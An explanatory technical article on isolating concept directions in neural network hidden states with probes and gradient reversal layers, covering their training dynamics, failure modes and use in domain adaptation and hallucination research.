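# Isolating a concept direction in a neural network with gradient reversal

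## Hidden states, concept directions and probes

Adversarial disentanglement is a method for isolating one property inside a neural network's activations. It trains a single direction in activation space so that one predictor should be able to predict the property from the component along that direction, while a second predictor should be unable to predict it from the rest of the activation. To train against the second predictor, the method uses a *gradient reversal layer*, which flips the sign of that predictor's training signal before it reaches the direction. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, used the method to look for a hallucination direction in models that answer questions about images.

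A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one such list per token at every layer. This list is the *hidden state*, a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, $d$ is 4,096. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the hidden state is the token's input vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). This running sum is called the "residual stream", but "residual" has a different meaning below. Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole text.

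### Directions and projections

A single entry of a hidden state rarely matches a concept a person could name, but a weighted combination of entries sometimes does. Such a combination corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that one fixed displacement represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces how such observations grew into the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. It also shows that the results depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on some analogy questions but less than 30% on a larger collection.

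Later evidence is better. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained linear predictors on the hidden states of a small network that had learned from move records of the board game Othello. The predictors were 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% accurate at telling whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The hidden states did represent the board linearly, but in terms of the player to move and the opponent rather than black and white.

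*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified model, that next-token training and gradient descent together push concepts toward linear form. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Some concepts don't fit the pattern at all, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. A method that trains a single direction therefore assumes that the concept has one in that particular model, layer and dataset.

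Suppose it holds, and let $v$ be the concept direction, a vector of length 1. Any hidden state then splits into a *projected component* along $v$ and a *residual*:

$$x_{\text{proj}} = (x\cdot v)\,v, \qquad x_{\text{res}} = x - (x\cdot v)\,v.$$

The state $x = (10, 5, 2)$ and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ have the dot product $x\cdot v = 6 + 4 + 0 = 10$. The projected component is therefore $10v = (6, 8, 0)$, and the residual is $(4, -3, 2)$. The two add up to $x$ and are orthogonal, since $6\cdot 4 + 8\cdot(-3) + 0\cdot 2 = 0$.

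This split works for every unit vector, even a random one, so it doesn't by itself show that a direction has meaning. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about their own method. When the hidden state has 4,096 entries, one number determines the projected component, while the residual can still vary in 4,095 independent directions.

### Probes and training steps

A *probe* is a small predictor that takes a hidden state and outputs a guess at some label, while the network that produced the state stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind as a tool for studying what each layer contributes. For a yes/no label $y$, equal to 1 or 0, a linear probe computes

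$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to $y = 1$. The usual score for such a guess is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. On data with equally many examples of each label, a predictor that ignores the state and always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

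Training means changing $w$ and $b$ to lower the average loss. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one per adjustable number, and for this probe the part belonging to $w$ has a simple form, $(p-y)\,x$. A *gradient step* moves the weights a small distance against it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p-y)\,x,$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Start with all weights at zero and feed in the state $(10, 5, 2)$ with label 1. The probe outputs 0.5, so the gradient is $(-5, -2.5, -1)$, and a step with $\eta = 0.01$ sets the weights to $(0.05, 0.025, 0.01)$. On the same state the probe now outputs about 0.66, and its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.42. Training repeats this over many examples.

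The chain rule lets the gradient continue past the probe into whatever computed the probe's input. Ordinary probing stops the gradient there, but adversarial disentanglement lets it continue one stage further and change $v$ as well.

### Two directions from the same labels

One common way to get a concept direction from labeled states is to train a linear probe and use its weights, scaled to length 1. Another, which needs no training, is to subtract the average of the states with label 0 from the average of those with label 1. The result, also scaled to length 1, is the *mean-difference direction*.

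The mean difference and the best linear predictor generally point in different directions. In a small example, each hidden state has three numbers. The first and third average $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, and the second is unrelated to the concept. All three have independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 2 on the third. The mean difference is $(2, 0, 2)$, which weights the first and third numbers equally. The best linear predictor gives the noisier third number less weight and points along $(4, 0, 1)$. With equally many examples of each label, it classifies about 87% correctly, against 81% for the mean difference.

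The general formula behind the second vector is $\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe shares this direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, but this assumes unlimited data. A few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions constrain the probe's direction much less. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network for 148 visual concepts, such as dog, car and building, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but many directions can do that, and the one a probe learns depends partly on the optimizer.

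*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues for using the mean difference rather than logistic regression. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not quite orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature to avoid interference, which improves prediction but means the weights no longer point along the truth direction.

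### An informative direction and an uninformative residual

Adversarial disentanglement looks for a direction $v$ such that the projected component contains the signal and the residual does not. Cheng and colleagues express both requirements as cross-entropy losses. They give a vision-language model an image and a question, such as whether the image contains some object, then record the hidden state at the last token and label it by whether the model's answer is correct. A *classifier* predicts this label from $x_{\text{proj}}$, while an *adversary* tries to predict it from $x_{\text{res}}$. Both are three-layer networks, so they can detect nonlinear patterns. A good $v$ keeps the classifier's loss low and the adversary's loss high, even though the adversary is trained to lower its loss.

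An ordinary probe ensures only the first requirement, because its loss does not include the residual. Its gradient contains the factor $p - y$, the probe's error, so the weights hardly change once that error is small, no matter how much evidence of the concept remains elsewhere in the state.

In the three-number example, after subtracting the states' projection onto the best predictor's direction, $(4, 0, 1)/\sqrt{17}$, the class means still differ along $(-1, 0, 4)$. A predictor trained on this residual alone is about 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe was trained correctly, but it gave the third number less weight because the first was less noisy, so most of the third number's label information stayed in the residual.

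### Three meanings of "captures"

People who work with such vectors often say that a direction "captures" a concept. The word covers three different claims, and experiments have shown that one can be true without another.

The direction may *predict the label*, which is what accuracy measures and is easy to achieve. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took images without a horse that a horse probe had wrongly accepted, labeled them "horse", and trained a second probe on them. They repeated this for their other concepts. The second probes' training images never contained the concept, yet these probes averaged 74% accuracy on real test images, against 81% for the normal probes. The second probes had learned a *dataset artifact*, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being part of the concept. The normal probes had evidently learned much of it too, since the cosine similarity between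 the two directions averaged 0.62 (identical directions would give 1).

The direction may *encode the concept*. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, defined this strictly in a LessWrong post: the projected component depends on the input only through the concept, and the residual depends only on everything else. For example, if $v$ encodes gender in this sense, the hidden states for "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" have different projected components and identical residuals. The two requirements of adversarial disentanglement resemble this definition, but they use a label in place of the concept, which can cause problems when the two differ. Cheng and colleagues want to isolate hallucination, but their label records wrong answers, so they describe the vector as correlated with hallucination.

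Finally, the network may *use the direction* when it computes its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a probe gives evidence only about the first. Testing use requires changing the hidden state along $v$ and observing the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with Llama-2-7B and the birth years of well-known people. They fitted a least-squares probe for the year, then replaced one person's component along the probe direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. It did not, and the error was 13.7, the same as when the hidden state was left unchanged. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years worse, with an error of 0.25 against 0.07, but swapping components along its direction reduced the output error to 7.1.

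They explain that if the states are split into uncorrelated directions, the least-squares weight on each direction is the states' covariance with the target along that direction, divided by their variance along it. Where the states barely vary, a small chance covariance therefore produces a very large weight. The penalty limits these weights by keeping the divisor from getting too close to zero.

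Testing on fresh data would have exposed the bad Llama probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside its training set. In a toy transformer, the same kind of probe passed that check and still had almost no effect on the output. The theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes predict yes/no labels. The Llama probe's direction was 85 degrees from one that Emneby and colleagues had trained directly on the effect of the swaps, so the residual left after subtracting the probe's direction would still contain almost all of the effective one.

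Yes/no concepts show a similar gap between how well a direction classifies and how much it changes the model's output. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark shifted the hidden states of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B toward "true". With probes trained on statements about cities, the mean-difference direction closed 77% of the difference between the model's verdicts on false and true statements. The logistic direction closed only 13%, although the two classified about equally well. This contrast nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the figures were 58% and 55%. Sadeghi and Becker later compared a range of directions in three newer models, holding constant the disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness, the direction that predicted best moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best predictor had about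 as much effect as the mean difference.

Changing a model's behavior by adding a direction does not show that the direction encodes the concept, either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference from text unrelated to facts, labeled only by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. A probe built from that text classified statements as true or false worse than chance on some of their datasets. Yet adding its direction to the hidden states of false statements moved LLaMA-2-13B 70% of the way to treating them as true. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 across the statements in that test.

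## The gradient reversal layer and its training dynamics

An adversary is trained to lower its prediction loss, while the direction it works against is trained to raise that same loss. Training software normally updates every weight to lower one loss, so it can't do both at once without a modification. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the *gradient reversal layer*, or GRL, which has no weights and sits between a representation and the adversary. During the forward pass, the GRL copies its input. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, where the *reversal strength* $\lambda$ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses.

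They wrote the layer as a "pseudo-function" with two equations:

$$R_\lambda(z) = z, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dz} = -\lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As calculus the equations contradict each other, since the derivative of a plain copy is $I$. The contradiction does no harm in practice, because the software applies whatever backward rule a programmer attaches to a layer.

Call the part of the model before the layer the *encoder*, with weights $\theta$ and output $z$. A classifier with weights $\phi$ and loss $L_c$ takes $z$ directly. The adversary, with weights $\psi$ and loss $L_a$, takes $z$ through the GRL. An ordinary gradient step on $L_c + L_a$ then changes the weights as follows:

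$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta}\right)\\
\phi &\leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial \phi}\\
\psi &\leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \psi}
\end{aligned}$$

The classifier and the adversary both train normally. The gradient reversal layer changes only the encoder's update, where it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$, so the encoder is trained to lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's. At $\lambda = 0$, the adversary becomes an ordinary probe. In adversarial disentanglement, the network stays frozen, so the only encoder weights are the entries of the concept direction.

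The plus sign in $L_c + L_a$ is easy to get wrong. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015), the longer version of the work, prints the combined objective with a minus sign in front of the adversary's loss and a gradient reversal inside it. Implementing this formula literally would train the encoder to help the adversary and the adversary to raise its own loss. The paper's update rules are correct.

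### One step by hand

A model with two weights is enough to show how a training step works. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, so $z = wx$, and the adversary outputs $q = \sigma(az)$, its probability for label 1. The data are $x = 1$ with label 1 and $x = -1$ with label 0. The weights start at $w = 1$ and $a = 2$, the reversal strength is $\lambda = 1$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. There is no classifier, so the encoder's only gradient comes from the adversary.

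For $x = 1$, the adversary receives $z = 1$ and outputs $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, which gives a loss of 0.127. Its error $q - y$ is $-0.119$. The gradient for $a$ is the error times $z$, also $-0.119$, so the step raises $a$ from 2 to 2.012. The gradient with respect to $z$ is the error times $a$, or $-0.238$. Without the GRL, this gradient would raise $w$ to 1.024 and make the two inputs easier to tell apart. The GRL reverses its sign to $+0.238$, so $w$ falls to 0.976. The input $x = -1$ produces the same gradients for both weights, so averaging over the two examples gives the same updates.

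The adversary's change alone would have lowered the adversary's loss to 0.126, and the encoder's change alone would have raised it to 0.133. Together they raise it to 0.131. The encoder has moved toward $w = 0$, where both inputs produce $z = 0$ and no predictor can separate them.

### Why no single loss has these updates as its gradient

In ordinary training each sufficiently small step lowers the loss, so the loss doubles as a record of progress. One could hope for some other function $F$ that plays this role here, with the GRL's updates as its gradient. In the two-weight example, with $L$ as the adversary's loss, $F$ would have to satisfy

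$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = -\lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Now differentiate the left equation with respect to $a$ and the right one with respect to $w$. For a smooth function the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the two results must agree:

$$-\lambda\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial a} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial a}.$$

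Since $\lambda$ is positive, this holds only when the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, which means changing the encoder never changes the adversary's gradient. The adversary would then serve no purpose, so no such $F$ exists.

The encoder and the classifier lower the function $E = L_c - \lambda L_a$, while the adversary raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky defined the solution as a *saddle point* of $E$, where the encoder and classifier can't change their weights to lower $E$ any further and the adversary can't change its weights to raise it. But $E$ need not rise or fall steadily during training, so an experimenter can learn very little from plotting it.

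### Origin in domain adaptation

Ganin and Lempitsky built the layer for *domain adaptation*, where a model learns from one kind of data and makes predictions about another. They had labeled images from a *source* domain, such as handwritten digits, and unlabeled images from a *target* domain, such as digits on a busy background. The classifier learned to recognize digits from the source images. The adversary received images from both domains and predicted each one's *domain label*, which records whether the image came from the source or the target and so needs no manual annotation.

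The motivation was a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Apart from terms for sample size, the error on the target domain is at most the error on the source domain, plus a measure of how well a predictor can tell the domains apart, plus the combined error of the best single predictor for both. In practice, researchers estimate the middle term as $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a trained domain predictor. The estimate is 2 when the predictor makes no mistakes and 0 when it does no better than chance. A GRL is meant to reduce the middle term but doesn't address the last one, so an encoder could mix the two domains thoroughly and still place a target "3" among the source "8"s.

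The best-known test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as the source and the same kind of digits blended into patches of color photographs as the target. A network trained only on the source images classified 57.5% of the target images correctly, and adding the GRL raised this to 81.5%. A network trained on labeled target images reached 98.9%. The method failed when the target was instead a set of photographed house numbers. Ganin and Lempitsky reported this failure and knew of no unsupervised method that could handle the case.

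They didn't keep $\lambda$ fixed. An adversary that has just started training sends back mostly noise, so they raised the reversal strength gradually:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The rise is quick: $\lambda_p$ is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They picked the 10 without tuning it.

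*Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) still lists domain-adversarial networks among the common techniques. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues applied the gradient reversal layer to hallucination directions, using adversarial disentanglement. In domain adaptation, the classifier and the adversary predict different labels from the same representation, while in adversarial disentanglement they predict the same label from different parts of the hidden state.

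### Spirals and step sizes

Ganin and Lempitsky stated that gradient descent with the layer converges to a saddle point. It doesn't always, and the two-weight example is already a counterexample. When $w$ and $a$ are small, the adversary's loss is close to $\log 2 - wa/2$. Up to a constant factor in the step size, the encoder is therefore lowering the product $wa$ while the adversary raises it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta a, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \eta w.$$

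The only saddle point is $w = a = 0$. After one step the squared distance from it is

$$(w - \eta a)^2 + (a + \eta w)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(w^2 + a^2),$$

so the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ every time. With $\eta = 0.1$ it grows 1.64-fold over 100 steps, and the weights spiral outward. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.01$ and ten times as many steps, the weights make about the same number of turns and end up 5% farther out than they began. Infinitely small steps would trace a perfect circle.

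*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the general case as a game with three players. The encoder, the classifier and the adversary each have their own loss and control only their own weights. A *local Nash equilibrium* is a point where no player can lower its loss by making a small change to its weights alone. This is a weaker condition than a joint optimum. In one of the paper's examples, the encoder and the classifier have one weight each, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, and share the loss $\tfrac12(\omega_1^2 + 4\omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2)$. At $(0, 0)$ neither player can lower the loss alone, but moving both weights to $(-1, 1)$ lowers it from 0 to $-1$.

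Near an equilibrium the weights generally do two things at once: they move inward at some rate $\alpha$ and rotate at some rate $\beta$. (Technically, $-\alpha \pm i\beta$ are eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the updates change with the weights.) Ordinary loss minimization has no rotation because its matrix is symmetric. The reversed sign breaks the symmetry. With infinitely small steps any positive $\alpha$ is enough for convergence, but a gradient step of finite length follows the tangent to the curve and so lands slightly outside it. Acuna and colleagues show that when rotation is faster than the inward motion, the inward motion outweighs this error only if

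$$\eta < \frac{2\alpha}{\beta^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

For the product $wa$, $\alpha$ is zero and no step size works.

They illustrate the limit with a three-weight game in which the encoder and the adversary interact strongly, so that $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta \approx 99$. The formula gives a largest usable step size of about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, apparently a factor-of-ten error. With infinitely small steps, the game would reach its equilibrium quickly, but it diverges at a step size of 0.001, which is ordinary in most neural network training.

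Their remedy comes from the numerical solution of differential equations. Plain gradient descent is Euler's method, the crudest solver available, and better solvers follow a curve more closely at the same step size. Write $g(\omega)$ for all the players' gradients at the weights $\omega$, with the encoder's already reversed. The second-order Runge–Kutta method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then moves from the original point using the average of the old and new gradients:

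$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(g(\omega) + g\big(\omega - \eta\, g(\omega)\big)\Big).$$

On the product $wa$ this reduces the growth factor per step to $\sqrt{1 + \eta^4/4}$. Over 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the saddle point grows by about 0.1% instead of 64%. The distance still doesn't shrink, because even an exact solver would circle the saddle point. Acuna and colleagues prove convergence assuming that training starts near an equilibrium with some inward pull, which they acknowledge is hard to check in a real network.

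The experiments support the method. In the VisDA-2017 benchmark, a model trained on synthetic renderings of objects must recognize real photographs. Replacing tuned gradient descent with the second-order solver raised the accuracy of a domain-adversarial network from 71.7% to 73.8%. For a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% and peaked after 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. Each iteration with the solver takes two gradient computations, so it reached the peak after 21,000 computations, still fewer than the 29,500 for gradient descent. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the solver, because Acuna and colleagues also raised the learning rate and, in the first case, changed the batch size. In theory, though, a better solver is what allows the higher learning rate.

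In tests on handwritten digits, plain gradient descent tolerated larger steps than gradient descent with momentum. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable of the three and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Outliers in the data can also destabilize training. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, cites earlier work in which they produced very large adversary gradients, and capping the gradient prevented the resulting instability.

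### A confident adversary sends little gradient

Even with a stable solver, the encoder may receive the wrong amount of gradient. In the worked step, the gradient with respect to $z$ was the adversary's error times the adversary's weight. The error has size 0.01 when the adversary assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label, and 0.5 when it assigns probability 0.5. For the same adversary weight, examples that carry the signal most clearly therefore change the encoder fifty times less than examples on the boundary between the labels.

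Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025) describes a way to remove unwanted knowledge from a language model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, by making the model's internal representation of a request for it indistinguishable from that of a harmless request. They report that a GRL worked less well for this than training in phases. In each phase, they trained a classifier to convergence on the model's hidden states, froze it, and changed the layers below it to lower its probability for the unwanted topic. Then they retrained the classifier and repeated the process. They suggest the mismatch in gradient size as a possible reason for the difference but don't demonstrate it, and they give no figures for the comparison.

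The paper's explanation is incomplete at best, because the phased method has much the same problem. Its loss is the classifier's probability $p$ itself, and the slope of $p$ with respect to the classifier's *logit* (the number that goes into $\sigma$) is $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, so a confidently classified request produces a gradient about 25 times smaller than a borderline one. The more important difference may be that in the phased method a fully trained classifier guides every change to the model, whereas training with a GRL updates the classifier and the model at the same time. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between the two explanations.

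Weak gradients from a confident adversary are a long-standing problem in domain adaptation. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that the adversary can converge early in training, after which the encoder's gradient vanishes. The standard remedy comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a predictor that tells its output from real images. The encoder lowers the loss that the adversary would have if the labels were swapped, instead of raising the adversary's loss on the correct label. When the adversary gives the correct label probability $q$, this changes the size of the slope of the encoder's loss with respect to the logit from $1 - q$ to $q$, which at $q = 0.99$ is an increase from 0.01 to 0.99.

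*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) recommends these *inverted labels* because they keep the same fixed points and give stronger gradients. But Ganin and Lempitsky tried them in 2014 and saw no significant improvement. They expected a benefit mainly early in training and when the two domains are very different, which is when an adversary becomes confident fastest.

### An encoder can win without hiding anything

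Gradient reversal trains the encoder to maximize the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary's predictions are confidently wrong, not when they are uncertain. The encoder can therefore achieve a high loss while leaving the concept signal easy to detect.

This happens in the two-weight example if training continues. After 21 steps $w$ has fallen to 0.04, the two inputs almost coincide, and the adversary gives the correct label a probability of 0.52, so stopping here would be close to ideal. But $a$ has risen to 2.25, which makes the encoder's gradient larger than at any earlier point, and the next step takes $w$ past zero. After 30 steps $w$ is $-1.35$, the adversary gives the correct label a probability of 0.07, and its loss has gone from 0.127 to 2.60. Yet the two inputs are 2.7 apart in $z$, farther than their initial distance of 2, and inverting the adversary's answers would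 give the correct label every time.

The problem is visible in the adversary's loss during training. A loss well above the 0.69 of a constant guess means that the adversary is systematically wrong, so $z$ still contains the label. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested treating a high adversary error as a sign of successful adaptation, but this is safe only up to the error of a constant guess.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, illustrate the issue with three categories, where category 1 is correct. An adversary that outputs probabilities of (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) has the same loss as one that outputs (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), but the first output still separates category 2 from category 3. They propose training the encoder to maximize the *entropy* of the adversary's output, which is highest when all categories have equal probability, while the adversary still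 minimizes its usual loss. In the two-weight example, the encoder's gradient is then zero at $w = 0$ for any value of $a$, so $w$ settles there instead of passing through. Roy and Boddeti found the same contrast in their own small linear game, with the label predictor's weight fixed at zero. Training on the reversed loss never settled, while the entropy version converged.

Another test compared the reversed loss with maximum entropy on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The encoder had to preserve the person's identity and hide the direction of the light. A fresh predictor, trained after the encoder was finished, identified the lighting in 57% of images under the reversed loss and 40% under maximum entropy, and identity accuracy was 89% in both cases. The 57% comes from an earlier paper rather than a rerun, and 40% is still twice the 20% expected from guessing among five equally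 common directions. On census data, where the aim was to predict income without revealing gender, the gap was smaller, at 67.7% against 65.5%.

How much the entropy target helps should depend on how good the adversary is. If the adversary always outputs the true probability of each label given $z$, its average loss equals the average entropy of its output, so the two encoder objectives have the same value. They differ only when the adversary has not caught up with the encoder's changes or is too simple for the pattern in $z$. In practice that is most of the time, since a GRL changes the encoder at every step. Maximizing entropy also means that the encoder's part of the training needs no labels, because the entropy depends only on the adversary's output.

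### An adversary that lags behind

The opposite extreme is an adversary that has learned nothing. With $a = 0$, it assigns every input a probability of 0.5, and the gradient it sends back is the error times zero. This gradient doesn't change the encoder, even if $z$ still contains information about the label. The adversary's loss is 0.69, the same as if the encoder had removed the signal completely, so the loss curve can't distinguish successful removal from an adversary that has learned nothing. Telling them apart requires training a new predictor on the finished representation.

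The $\lambda$ schedule could easily have slowed the adversary's early training. Ganin and colleagues write their updates with $\lambda$ multiplying both the adversary's own gradient and the reversed one. The schedule gives $\lambda_p = 0.05$ one percent of the way through training, so the adversary would have learned at a twentieth of its normal speed when it had barely been trained. They avoided this by applying the schedule only to the encoder and keeping the adversary's multiplier at 1, so that it trained as fast as the classifier. Anyone who copies the formula and applies the schedule to the whole adversary loss will slow the adversary in early training.

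Besides learning quickly, an adversary has to be flexible enough to detect the patterns that matter. Ganin and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee holds only if the adversary can represent every rule that the classifier can, and a linear adversary paired with a three-layer classifier doesn't meet this condition. Slowness is easier to address, through a higher learning rate, several adversary updates for each encoder update, or retraining to convergence, as Easley and Farquhar did. These remedies take extra computation, and a stronger adversary becomes confident sooner, which weakens the gradient under a plain GRL.

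### Alternating training and the domain-confusion loss

Ganin and Lempitsky point out that one can get identical updates without a GRL by giving the encoder and the adversary separate losses, $-\lambda L_a$ and $L_a$. The layer is a compact way to apply both updates simultaneously. Other methods change either the timing of the updates or the encoder's loss.

*Alternating training* updates the adversary with the encoder frozen, then the encoder with the adversary frozen. On the product $wa$, this change in timing alone removes the outward spiral. If the encoder is updated first and the adversary's update uses the new value of $w$, the distance from the saddle point varies by about 5% at $\eta = 0.1$, but it neither keeps growing nor shrinks toward zero. Alternating training adds a setting, the number of updates each side makes per turn, and usually requires more computation.

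The evidence on whether to use a GRL or alternating training is mixed. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) originally used a three-step alternating procedure in which two classifiers acted as the adversary. Replacing it with a single step using a GRL worked equally well for labeling the regions of an image. Easley and Farquhar found that alternating training worked better for language models, but their phases trained the classifier far more than a three-step cycle does.

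*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) uses a *domain-confusion loss*, which trains the encoder to lower the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and equal probabilities for all domains. Like maximum entropy, this loss rewards the encoder when the adversary is uncertain rather than when it is wrong. A GRL can't implement either objective, because the encoder's gradient is not a multiple of the adversary's.

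The table compares the encoder losses in the two-label case. It gives the slope of each loss with respect to the adversary's logit, at three values of the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct label. The encoder pushes this probability down when the slope is positive and up when it is negative.

| Encoder's loss | Probability 0.99 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
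| Reversed loss (GRL) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Inverted labels | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Domain confusion | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The gradient reversal layer (GRL) gives the features the largest gradient when the adversary is wrong, and only a weak one when the adversary assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label. Inverted labels give a strong gradient at 0.99 but keep driving the probability down after it reaches 0.5. Like the GRL, they can therefore leave the adversary confidently wrong and the concept still readable from the features. The maximum-entropy loss has zero gradient at 0.5, but its gradient at 0.99 is nearly as weak as the GRL's. Of the four methods, only the domain-confusion loss has a strong gradient at 0.99 and zero gradient at 0.5.

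## Splitting a hidden state into one direction and a residual

A gradient reversal layer can remove a signal from a representation. That is enough for domain adaptation, but isolating a concept also requires capturing the signal somewhere else. Early designs trained encoders to separate information into two spaces. Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement (AOD), the 2026 method for hallucinations, keeps the network frozen and splits its hidden state into a single direction and a residual.

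### Earlier designs with two spaces

*Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis et al., 2016) uses separate features for the unwanted domain signal. A shared encoder processes images from both domains, and each domain also has a private encoder. A classifier predicts the object from the shared features alone, while an adversary behind a GRL trains the shared encoder to remove domain information. A decoder reconstructs the image from the sum of the shared and private features. If the adversary removes background color from the shared features, for example, the decoder can get it only from the private ones.

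Another loss discourages overlap between the two sets of features. For one domain it is

$$\lVert H_c^\top H_p \rVert_F^2,$$

where each row of $H_c$ holds one image's shared features and the same row of $H_p$ holds its private features. Each entry of the product multiplies one shared feature by one private feature and adds up the results over all images. The loss is the sum of the squared entries. For features that average zero, it vanishes when no shared feature correlates with any private one.

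Uncorrelated features can still contain the same information. Suppose a private feature is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a shared feature is its square. Their products are −1, 0 and 1, which add up to zero, so the features are uncorrelated even though the private feature determines the shared one. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that this loss may be too weak to remove redundancy and uses a domain classifier instead.

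On the digits blended into photographs, a domain-adversarial network without private encoders classified 77.4% of the target images correctly, and the full design classified 83.2% correctly. Without the overlap loss, the full design's accuracy fell to 80.3%, so about half of the gain came from the private encoders and the decoder. Bousmalis and colleagues tuned all versions on 1,000 labeled target images, which a truly unsupervised method wouldn't have.

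In this design, no predictor tests whether the private features contain the domain signal. John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, used predictors on both parts of a split vector. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and regenerates the sentence from it, on Yelp and Amazon reviews. They divided the vector into 8 numbers for style, which was sentiment in this case, and 128 for content. A classifier predicts the sentiment from the style part, and an adversary predicts it from the content part. They trained the encoder to improve the classifier's predictions and maximize the entropy of the adversary's output, so the method needs no GRL. A second classifier predicts content from the content part, and a second adversary predicts it from the style part. They approximated content by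 the sentence's words, leaving out sentiment words and very common ones.

To change a review's sentiment, they kept the content part and replaced the style part with the average for the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier then labeled the sentiment of the rewritten Yelp reviews. Without any of the extra losses, 10.6% had the intended sentiment. This rose to 76.7% with only the sentiment classifier's loss, 78.2% with only the sentiment adversary's, and 91.2% with both. So concentrating sentiment in the style part and removing it from the content part each helped.

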